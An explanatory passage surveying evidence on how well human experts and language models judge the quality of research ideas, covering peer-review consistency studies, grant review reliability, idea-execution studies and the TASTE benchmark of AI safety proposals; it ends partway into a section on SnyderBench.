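# How Well AI Judges the Quality and Promise of Research Ideas

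## What does it mean to judge a research idea well?

An AI alignment team, which works to make AI systems act as people intend, has ten research proposals but only enough money and computing time for one. Each proposal sets out a question and a plan for testing it, and none has results yet. A poor choice may waste months. Choosing well takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in.

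Until recently only people could make such a choice. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write the code for an experiment, run it and report the results. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of how staff work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that once a model can run the experiments, the question for people becomes which ones to run. Companies seem to have left that decision to people so far. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites a May 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which covered AI agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

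### Where the notion comes from

Writers on research taste often cite *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk by a Bell Labs mathematician on why so few scientists make significant contributions. Hamming attributed this in large part to their choice of problems. He thought the average scientist spends almost all their time on problems they don't believe are important.

Hamming called a problem important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it, so importance in this sense includes tractability. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important by this definition, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, though each would have earned a Nobel Prize and any amount of money. Hamming said great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea suggests a way to attack one.

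The evidence in the talk is anecdotal. Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems of their field were, then which important problems they were working on, and finally why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not going to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him. One of them, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer, did not change his research, and soon afterwards became head of his department. One man's career can't show that the habit of asking produced the success. Hamming also observed that people who work with their office doors open are more likely to end up doing important things, but he admitted that he could not prove which caused which.

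Later definitions of "research taste" differ in scope, so two papers that report on it may have measured different skills. The machine-learning researcher Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, stays close to Hamming and uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, include the intuitions and judgment behind a researcher's decisions throughout a project. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, name three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They acknowledge that their own test doesn't measure the first, because it gives every model a fixed problem.

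### The judgments inside research taste

A judge can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another, as an invented proposal shows. Suppose one of the team's ten plans aims to detect when a language model is lying. The researchers will instruct the model to lie in 2,000 answers and tell the truth in 2,000 others. They will record the numbers the model computes internally while producing each answer, then train a probe, a small classifier, to use those numbers to separate the lies from the truths. They will call the project a success if the probe classifies 90% of a fresh batch of such answers correctly.

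The plan does well on importance because a working lie detector would be useful to almost everyone in the field. A probe is a reasonable way to try to build one. The plan's novelty depends on what others have done. If another group has already published the same probe on a different model, the plan adds little.

The plan is not sound. A plan is sound if the experiment could properly test its hypothesis, whatever the result. Here every lie follows an instruction to lie, so the probe could reach 90% by detecting the instruction, without learning anything about lying. The same flaw makes the likely result easy to predict. A judge who gives the plan a 95% chance of success will probably be right, but a team that funds it because of that forecast will waste its money.

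Now suppose the team repairs the plan by adding a second batch of answers, half of them lies that the model told without being instructed to. The probe classifies 97% of the instructed batch correctly but only 58% of the uninstructed one, where guessing would give 50%. A good researcher would suspect from this gap that the probe has been detecting the instruction to lie, while a careless one would just report the 97%. To test this suspicion, the team could instruct the model to lie only about geography, ask it an arithmetic question, and see whether the probe flags the truthful answer. That might take an afternoon, while collecting ten times as much data and training a new probe might take weeks and still not settle the question. Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment are part of taste, even though they come after the first results, because they determine what the team runs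 next before anyone knows how it will turn out.

### Four standards for the right answer

A judge model is a language model used to score, rank or choose between ideas, proposals or papers. To find out how well it judges, researchers need right answers to compare its judgments with, and they have used four kinds.

Expert preference labels treat a human expert's choice as correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5, and built its test from pairs that one researcher had placed at least two points apart with strong confidence. These labels can cover everything an expert cares about, including importance, and they exist even for ideas that nobody will ever carry out. Testing an idea properly often takes months, as Olah points out, so a researcher gets only a few real results a year, and a mentor's rating from 1 to 10 is a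 faster but noisy substitute. However, the labels measure agreement with people, so a judge loses a point for seeing a flaw the expert missed. Experts also often disagree, which means some labels are wrong and limits the score a perfect judge can get. If one label in five is wrong, a perfect judge scores 80%.

Reviewers' scores come from peer review, where several specialists score a paper for a conference or journal. There are many of these scores, and reviewers usually have to give reasons, so a researcher can check a judge model's criticisms as well as its score. But a reviewer normally sees a finished paper. The score reflects the results, the writing and how well the researchers carried out the work, and a dull idea with a striking result may well score higher than a good idea that failed. A model that predicts these scores has shown some skill at judging papers, but it might not have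 been able to pick the right proposal a year earlier.

Using citations and later literature as the standard lets the research community decide which ideas were good. *IdeaTaste* (2026), for instance, judges which choices were worth making by what researchers in four areas of computer science went on to do. This standard draws on the decisions of many people who committed their own time to the work. However, the evidence takes years to collect, and the standard rewards predicting what will be popular as much as recognizing what is true. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the Michelson and Morley experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. A model judging ideas in 1870 would have scored well by recommending more work on the aether. The standard also counts good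 ideas as bad if nobody took them up, because they leave no trace in the literature.

Judging an idea by its realized outcome means using what happened when somebody ran the experiment instead of relying on opinion. This is the only standard that can show the experts to be wrong. But running experiments is expensive, and most records cover only ideas that somebody already thought worth trying. The outcome also depends on who implements the experiment. Kanke had two language models implement experiments that other models had proposed, and language-model auditors found 18% of one implementer's experiments unsound and 3% of the other's. Because the implementer can affect the outcome, Jaffe and Sherburn use the same coding model in every run, regardless of who designs the experiments.

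A harder problem is that an experiment can work without being worth doing, or be worth doing without working. In Kanke's study, the proposing models set a numerical threshold for each experiment in advance. Reviewing models still found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. They found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that met it. The threshold can also be arbitrary. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewing models read all four results as support for it. Three of the proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

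Some studies therefore use a judge that already knows the outcome. Anthropic used real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the researcher's next step was better than the one the tested model proposed. Hindsight makes such a judgment better informed, but it is still an opinion, and in this study the opinion came from a model.

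### How the scores work

The simplest test is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two proposals and picks the better one. Guessing scores 50% on average. Many judge models also show position bias, favoring an item because of its place in the prompt, so a careful tester shows each pair in both orders and averages the results. With only 92 pairs, the size of the test by Baig and colleagues, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Scores vary even more by chance when the same proposal appears in several pairs.

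The chance level falls as the number of options grows. A random pick from the alignment team's ten proposals finds the best one 10% of the time. In Kanke's study, each model proposed five experiments and ranked them, so a random pick would match the auditors' favorite in 20% of cases. The models' first choices matched it in 38%, but picking whichever experiment the model wrote down first did about as well. Because chance is easy to beat, a simple rule like this is often a fairer baseline.

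Evaluating a judge that approves or rejects proposals one at a time requires two numbers. Recall is the share of good proposals it approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad ones it approves. Recall alone is not enough, because a judge that approves everything has perfect recall. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and the judge approves 18 of them along with 40 of the 80 bad ones. Its recall is 90%, but its false-positive rate is 50%, and fewer than a third of the 58 proposals it approved are good.

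Researchers compare whole rankings using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. With *n* items and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. Suppose a judge ranks the team's ten proposals exactly as the experts do, except that it swaps the first and the fourth. Two items are each three places off, so Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is 0.89. Despite this high correlation, if the team can afford only the judge's top proposal, it will fund the one the experts ranked fourth.

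A measure of forecasts should take confidence into account. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability given and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A judge that gives an experiment an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, while saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The models in Kanke's study scored 0.192 when they forecast whether their own experiments would meet their thresholds, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often the other experiments had done so. Brier scores from different sets of experiments are hard to compare, because some sets are easier to forecast. If only one experiment in twenty succeeds, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores below 0.05 without identifying which experiments are more likely to succeed.

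Contamination can make any of these scores misleading. If a language model's training text contains the answers to a test, the model can recall them instead of judging. For example, a model asked which of two methods from 2023 did better on a standard test may have been trained on the paper that reports the result. Testers guard against this by keeping their material private, as Jaffe and Sherburn do with their tasks, or by using very recent work. Kanke chose papers that first appeared between August and late September 2026 and ran the models in early October. However, exposure does not always raise a score. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before 2026 matched more of the human researchers' ideas than later models that might have been trained on them.

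### Why it matters for alignment research

In alignment, testers often cannot choose the standard for judging an idea, because much of the work has no agreed measurement that can confirm it succeeded. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, contrast this with research on making models more capable, where a team trains a model, measures it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether an advanced model would do serious harm once deployed cannot safely deploy it to find out, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much the results prove. Bowkis and colleagues include choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Forecasting the risks of future AI systems, an example that Baig and colleagues give, has no ground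 truth to check against. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about automating the alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check than about automating the rest, which he calls conceptual. For conceptual research, a judge model's score can be based on little except what experts prefer.

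## How well do human experts judge research ideas?

Expert preferences are a good standard only if experts tend to agree about the same work. The organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have tested this twice by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees and comparing their decisions. The committees had an easier task than someone choosing between proposals, because the papers included results.

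### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that went through both reviews, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

By 2021 the number of submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers and found no evidence that it had. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so two committees deciding at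 random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%. The actual disagreement rate was only about a third lower than that.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's marks of distinction, and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random lists of those lengths would have shared about one. But a paper that one committee rejected had only a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. Reviewers like these could help a team discard its weak proposals, but they would be less help in finding the best one, which a team that can fund only one project in ten also has to do.

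Later citations support the same conclusion. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the 414 accepted papers' review scores and their citation counts. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had identified poor papers well but had trouble recognizing good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations partly measure popularity, though, and any correlation shrinks when the sample contains only papers with high scores.

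Some of the disagreement comes from careless reading. In a few cases in 2021, one committee found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the members said in 48% of responses that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of responses and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

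Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers of the paper see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. The shared quality had a variance of 1.28, and the reviewer's own view had a variance of 1.27. After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

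### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers judge plans before any results exist, as the alignment team has to. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) obtained 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and analyzed about 89,000 of them, covering 24,690 applications. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The researchers measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It would be 1 if reviewers of the same application always gave it the same score. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

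Averaging several reviews raises reliability. If one review has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* independent reviews a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The funders collected three to five reviews per application on average, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, they would need 8 to 14 reviewers for every application, which few funders could afford.

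Reliability can be low even when reviewers' scores are close. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest differences between reviewers but the lowest reliability for a single review. Its applications received very similar scores, so small differences of opinion were enough to change their order. A research team choosing among ten competent proposals may well have the same difficulty.

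Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members, but these specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more debatable points, or funders may send them the most complex applications. Replacing a few eccentric reviewers would not help much, since stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

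### Ideas written by people and by a model

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked whether experts prefer research ideas from other experts or from a language model. They recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factuality, coding and social bias. The writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas and earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

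The competing ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. A program gave it related papers and had it generate 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The model then compared the candidates in pairs, and its top-ranked ideas went into the study. A third group contained model ideas that Si had picked by hand. Each group had 49 ideas with the same mix of topics. A language model rewrote every idea in one style so that reviewers wouldn't recognize the source by its prose. In a small check after this rewriting, experts distinguished human ideas from model ideas 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

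On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86, a statistically significant difference. The hand-picked model ideas averaged 5.78 for novelty. The model's ideas scored slightly lower than the human ideas on feasibility (6.30 against 6.53) and slightly higher overall (4.83 against 4.69), but chance could explain both differences. The hand-picked ideas averaged 5.32 overall, which suggests that the model was worse than Si at choosing among its own ideas.

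The human writers may have been capable of better ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores correlated much more strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) than with feasibility (0.10).

Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, then checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference. Reviewers of those papers could see results, which probably explains much of the difference.

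Judge models did even worse when Si and colleagues tested them against the reviewers' average scores. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet making pairwise comparisons, matched them 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o scored 50.0% when it rated ideas one at a time and 45.0% in pairwise comparisons, and the automated reviewer from a system called The AI Scientist scored 43.3%. The top and bottom quarters together contain only about 65 distinct ideas, so the best judge model trailed the human reviewers by about two ideas. These models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

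The same Claude ranker had done much better on ICLR submissions that Si and colleagues rewrote as proposals. When they paired accepted papers with rejected ones, it identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. One possible reason it did worse on new ideas is that a proposal rewritten from a finished paper describes a method that somebody has already made to work.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

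The reviewers in the first study could only guess whether an idea would work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics without learning its source. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts, also unaware of the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

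| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas as text | Human ideas carried out | Model ideas as text | Model ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores, losing their lead to the human ideas on each. With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. Poor implementation doesn't seem to explain the model ideas' larger drop, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

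A better explanation is that reviewers give a written idea credit for results that nobody has obtained yet. One reviewer in the first study thought a model's idea would deserve a place at any conference, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After the experiments were run, reviewers could see that one method hardly improved on a simple prompt and that another was very expensive to run. They also noticed missing comparisons and unsuitable measurements, which reviewers who saw only the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

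Ambitious plans can also make an idea look better before anyone carries it out. One model-generated idea proposed that native speakers of several languages judge the outputs, and a reviewer had called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea had to replace the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the finished project then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers also replaced the human evaluation in five other model-generated ideas, but in none of the human ideas. Removing all six from the analysis did not change the main result. Another model-generated idea called for a dataset that did not exist.

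Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 model ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness as text, compared with about 5.5 for all the model ideas in the first study. Some of the 24 had probably drawn generous reviewers, and new reviewers would probably have scored them lower even without any experiments. This could account for about half a point of the 1.9-point drop in effectiveness, but not for the rest.

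Within each group, the scores experts gave the written ideas also poorly predicted which projects would turn out well. The Spearman correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.12 for human ideas and −0.09 for model ideas. Both figures are imprecise because the groups were small, and inconsistent reviewing would weaken the correlation between the scores even if the experts had some foresight. Still, the figures give no evidence that reading the text was a good way to choose among the ideas.

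A small study suggests that rewriting an idea can also mislead a judge. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared untested rewrites of research ideas with the versions researchers had carried out. A judge given only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been real improvements, but nobody had run experiments to check.

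The execution study covered only prompting methods and ideas from one 2024 model, so a newer model's ideas might hold up better. Reviewers would still be unable to tell whether an idea worked just by reading it, though they could recognize that it was unusual.

### The agreement ceiling

A short calculation estimates how far disagreement between experts limits a perfect judge's score. Suppose one idea in each pair is truly better, and each of two experts picks it with probability *p*, independently of the other. They agree if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Their agreement rate is therefore

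*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*² − 2*p* + 1.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)². Experts who do better than guessing have a *p* above one half, so the positive root applies:

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2.

If two experts agree on 70% of pairs, the square root is √0.4, or about 0.63, and the agreement ceiling *p* is about 82%. A perfect judge would match about 82% of one expert's labels, compared with 70% for a second expert.

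A judge model can be more accurate than the expert whose labels are used to score it. Suppose the model matches 75% of the labels. If the expert picks the better idea with probability *p*, the model does so with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the model matches the expert with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 75% gives a *q* of about 90%, which is higher than *p*.

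The 56.1% agreement in the first study by Si and colleagues implies a ceiling of about 67%, compared with 78% for the NeurIPS papers and 83% for the ICLR papers. These figures are rough because the reviewers sorted ideas into a better and a worse group instead of comparing pairs. The formula doesn't apply to the NeurIPS committees' 77% agreement on whether to accept a paper, because committees reject most papers and would agree about 65% of the time even if they decided at random.

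The formula overestimates accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that every expert gets them right, and the other half are so close that every expert guesses. Two experts will agree on 75% of pairs. From that agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but their true accuracy is 75%.

Shared biases make agreement even more misleading as a measure of accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong if both accepted the papers with the most references. For a less extreme case, suppose that in a fifth of pairs, the worse idea has such an impressive write-up that every expert prefers it. In the remaining pairs, each expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on about 74% of pairs, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but each expert is right only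 64% of the time.

In that case, a perfect judge would match 64% of the labels, while a model that shared the experts' bias toward impressive writing and was otherwise as accurate as they are would match 74%, so the worse judge would score higher. Language models may pick up this bias because they learn from human writing.

Adding experts corrects only independent errors. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time. In the example with the impressive write-ups, however, even a hundred experts would choose the wrong idea in a fifth of the pairs. Because they would all agree, those labels would look like the most reliable in the test.

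## Do models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers?

Baig and colleagues found similar disagreement between experts while building TASTE, which tests whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Working alone, their ten researchers agreed on only 53% of proposal pairs. To get usable labels, the team had the researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgments the researchers felt sure of.

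### Building TASTE

The team started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month safety projects. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote a question that might have motivated it, to use as a prompt. In one prompt, a developer wants research that would explain why new attacks get past a defense that scores well on benchmarks. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each prompt. Several rounds of automated selection, with some human guidance, left three proposals for each of 45 prompts, or 135 in all. The model rewrote these to 200 to 300 words each.

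Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical language-model idea, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They were told to ignore small faults that a team could fix along the way, and to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, since all of them answered it well enough. The four then split into pairs, talked for about an hour per five prompts, and revised their own scores.

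The two pairs never spoke to each other, so the team could compare a researcher's revised preferences with those of two people who had not heard the discussion. The researcher and the other pair agreed 68% of the time when the researcher had strong confidence, but less than half the time when confidence was medium or weak, so discussion did not help by itself. Strong confidence without discussion gave 59% agreement. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, which suggests that the conversation added something beyond a second opinion. The samples are small, however, and the 68% figure is based on only about 60 comparisons.

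A language model sorted 129 disagreements in the researchers' transcripts by main cause and attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. Careful reading can prevent misreadings, but it can't settle the disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as whether a technique would generalize (23%), or from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

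For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the proposals in each pair to differ by at least two points, and they allowed pairs of proposals for different prompts. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in these pairs, so Baig and colleagues estimated how well people do by drawing an outside researcher's score for each proposal and checking whether the labeled winner had the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. In the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. All these figures describe clear cases, in which at least one confident expert saw a large difference.

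### How 19 models scored

The models received the same scoring instructions as the researchers and had to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The team presented each pair in both orders, once with the prompts and once without, and averaged the results.

| Agreement with the labels (%) | All 92 pairs | Different prompts, shown (74 pairs) | Same prompt, shown (18 pairs) | Same prompt, hidden (18 pairs) |
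|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | – |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |

Chance could explain Fable 5's 60%, because if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The other 18 models all scored within the normal range for guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models at general work.

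The more detailed results give better evidence of skill. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, where it writes little before answering, to 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Fable 5 also matched the labels on 69% of pairs from different prompts, or about 51 of 74. Random guessing would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, even though this was the highest of 38 scores in the same comparison and fell to 61% when the prompts were hidden.

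Changing the instructions affected scores as much as changing the model. Without the researchers' scoring guide, Fable 5 got only 46%. Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when the team asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction of a researcher's. Showing the models examples of the researchers' past ratings and comments, along with the guide, raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. Models with these examples often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like.

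The newest model in the test is Opus 5, from July 2026. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### Why the models chose differently

The models did worst when both proposals answered the same prompt. When shown the prompt, Fable 5 matched the labels on only 31% of these pairs, so it usually favored the proposal the researcher had rejected. Baig and colleagues suspected that the models were favoring whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to. They had Fable 5 classify the models' explanations for their choices. It attributed 42% of the choices between proposals for the same prompt mainly to how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% for proposals with different prompts.

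Hiding the prompt improved five leading models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-prompt pairs and did not change it on the others, which supports this explanation. The gain is only about three more correct answers per model out of 18 pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect matters in practice because a researcher who asks an assistant for ideas will usually want to compare several answers to one question.

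The models also showed position bias. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability that Qwen3.7-Max, an Alibaba model, gave to a proposal by an average of 25 percentage points. The change was 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 4 for Fable 5. Some of this was randomness, since Gemini's answer moved by 19 points when the team repeated the question in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46). Averaging the two orders should have cancelled any simple preference for the first or second position, so these models' choices probably had little to do with the proposals.

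The team also asked five models to compare the proposals separately on importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted which proposal the researchers preferred (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices much better (0.36 to 0.51), yet had almost no relation to the models' own choices. A model that gave more weight to its novelty ratings might have agreed with the researchers more often.

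### How much room the labels leave

The researchers who checked the labels agreed with them 77% of the time. If the checkers and the researchers who set the labels are equally accurate and err independently, the agreement-ceiling formula gives a ceiling of about 87%. The ceiling is higher if the labels are more accurate than the checks, which is plausible because the labels required strong confidence and the checks did not. The ceiling could be as low as 77% if the test mixes obvious pairs with toss-ups.

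Label errors do not explain the models' low scores. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a model that matches 60% of them picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Removing those pairs leaves 52, on which the researchers' agreement drops to 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. An 8-point gap on so few pairs could easily be due to chance. Also, two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model may score lower just because its preferences differ from theirs.

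Critics of the study also point out that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. The developers accept that the 77% comes from researchers who had talked with a colleague, and that this qualifies their claim that models do worse than researchers. They did not stage a discussion between models because they thought a capable model would make better use of a larger reasoning budget than of a script imitating two people. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning effort somewhat supports this, but most of the other models did not improve. A debate between models might still help them, and would make the comparison with researchers fairer.

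Another objection is that nobody thought about the proposals for long. The reading and discussion sessions came to about ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search the web for earlier work. An experiment by the same team suggests that quick reviews are a limitation. In December 2025 they entered two model-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues thought the better one ranked as high as it did partly because the selectors had so little time.

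The developers agree that 92 pairs is a small test. They expect their method of collecting labels to be more useful than the pairs themselves, though it is unclear whether training a model on such labels would improve its judgment elsewhere.

### A larger test in computer science

Scores are higher in *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which collected a much larger set of comparisons, more than 6,000 from 105 computer science researchers. The proposals came from 14 language models and from research agents, which are programs that lead a model through several steps of planning and revision. Each system received the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a real paper and had to propose a new method. The researchers compared two proposals without knowing which system had written each one, and could choose either, call a tie or reject both.

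Of 14 judge models that made the same comparisons, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the experts' overall preference most often, at 72.6% of the time, with ties counting as half. Most of the others, largely models from late 2025, scored between 62% and 66%. These models are older than the best ones in TASTE, so they probably had an easier task.

One reason is that the systems in Ideation Arena varied widely in quality. The weakest produced short outlines full of generic terms, while the strongest wrote out equations, algorithms and experimental plans. Experts would favor GPT-5.1's proposals over the lowest-ranked system's about 97% of the time, based on the ratings Chen and colleagues calculated. A judge can get such a pair right by noticing that one proposal is much less complete. In TASTE, a single model wrote all the proposals and polished them to the same length, which removes most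 of these clues.

Length alone had a modest effect. When two systems had similar ratings, experts chose the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on what they were judging, and the judge models did so in 51% to 62%. Some of the agreement between models and experts could therefore come from a shared preference for detail rather than an ability to recognize good ideas.

It is hard to tell how close the best judge came to the ceiling, because two reported measures of expert agreement imply different ceilings. Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, which would put the ceiling at about 68%, below Gemini's score. But they also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common choices, an alpha of 0.61 requires about 80% agreement, which would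 put the ceiling near 89%. Ties count as half votes, which probably pulls the 56.8% figure toward 50%.

The judges did worst on feasibility. Gemini matched the experts on only 64.6% of those comparisons, and just two other models exceeded 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to spot ideas that sound plausible but have weak methods. Experts also agreed with each other least about feasibility, so noisier labels may explain part of the drop.

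### Better designs, weaker questions

A proposal can have a good design but a dull question, and an overall preference doesn't show which of the two decided it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated design from question in a test called SnyderBench, which evaluates the proposals that models write rather than their choices between other people's. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, each made 15 attempts to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good work, they received summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a prominent political economist and Hall's former PhD advisor.

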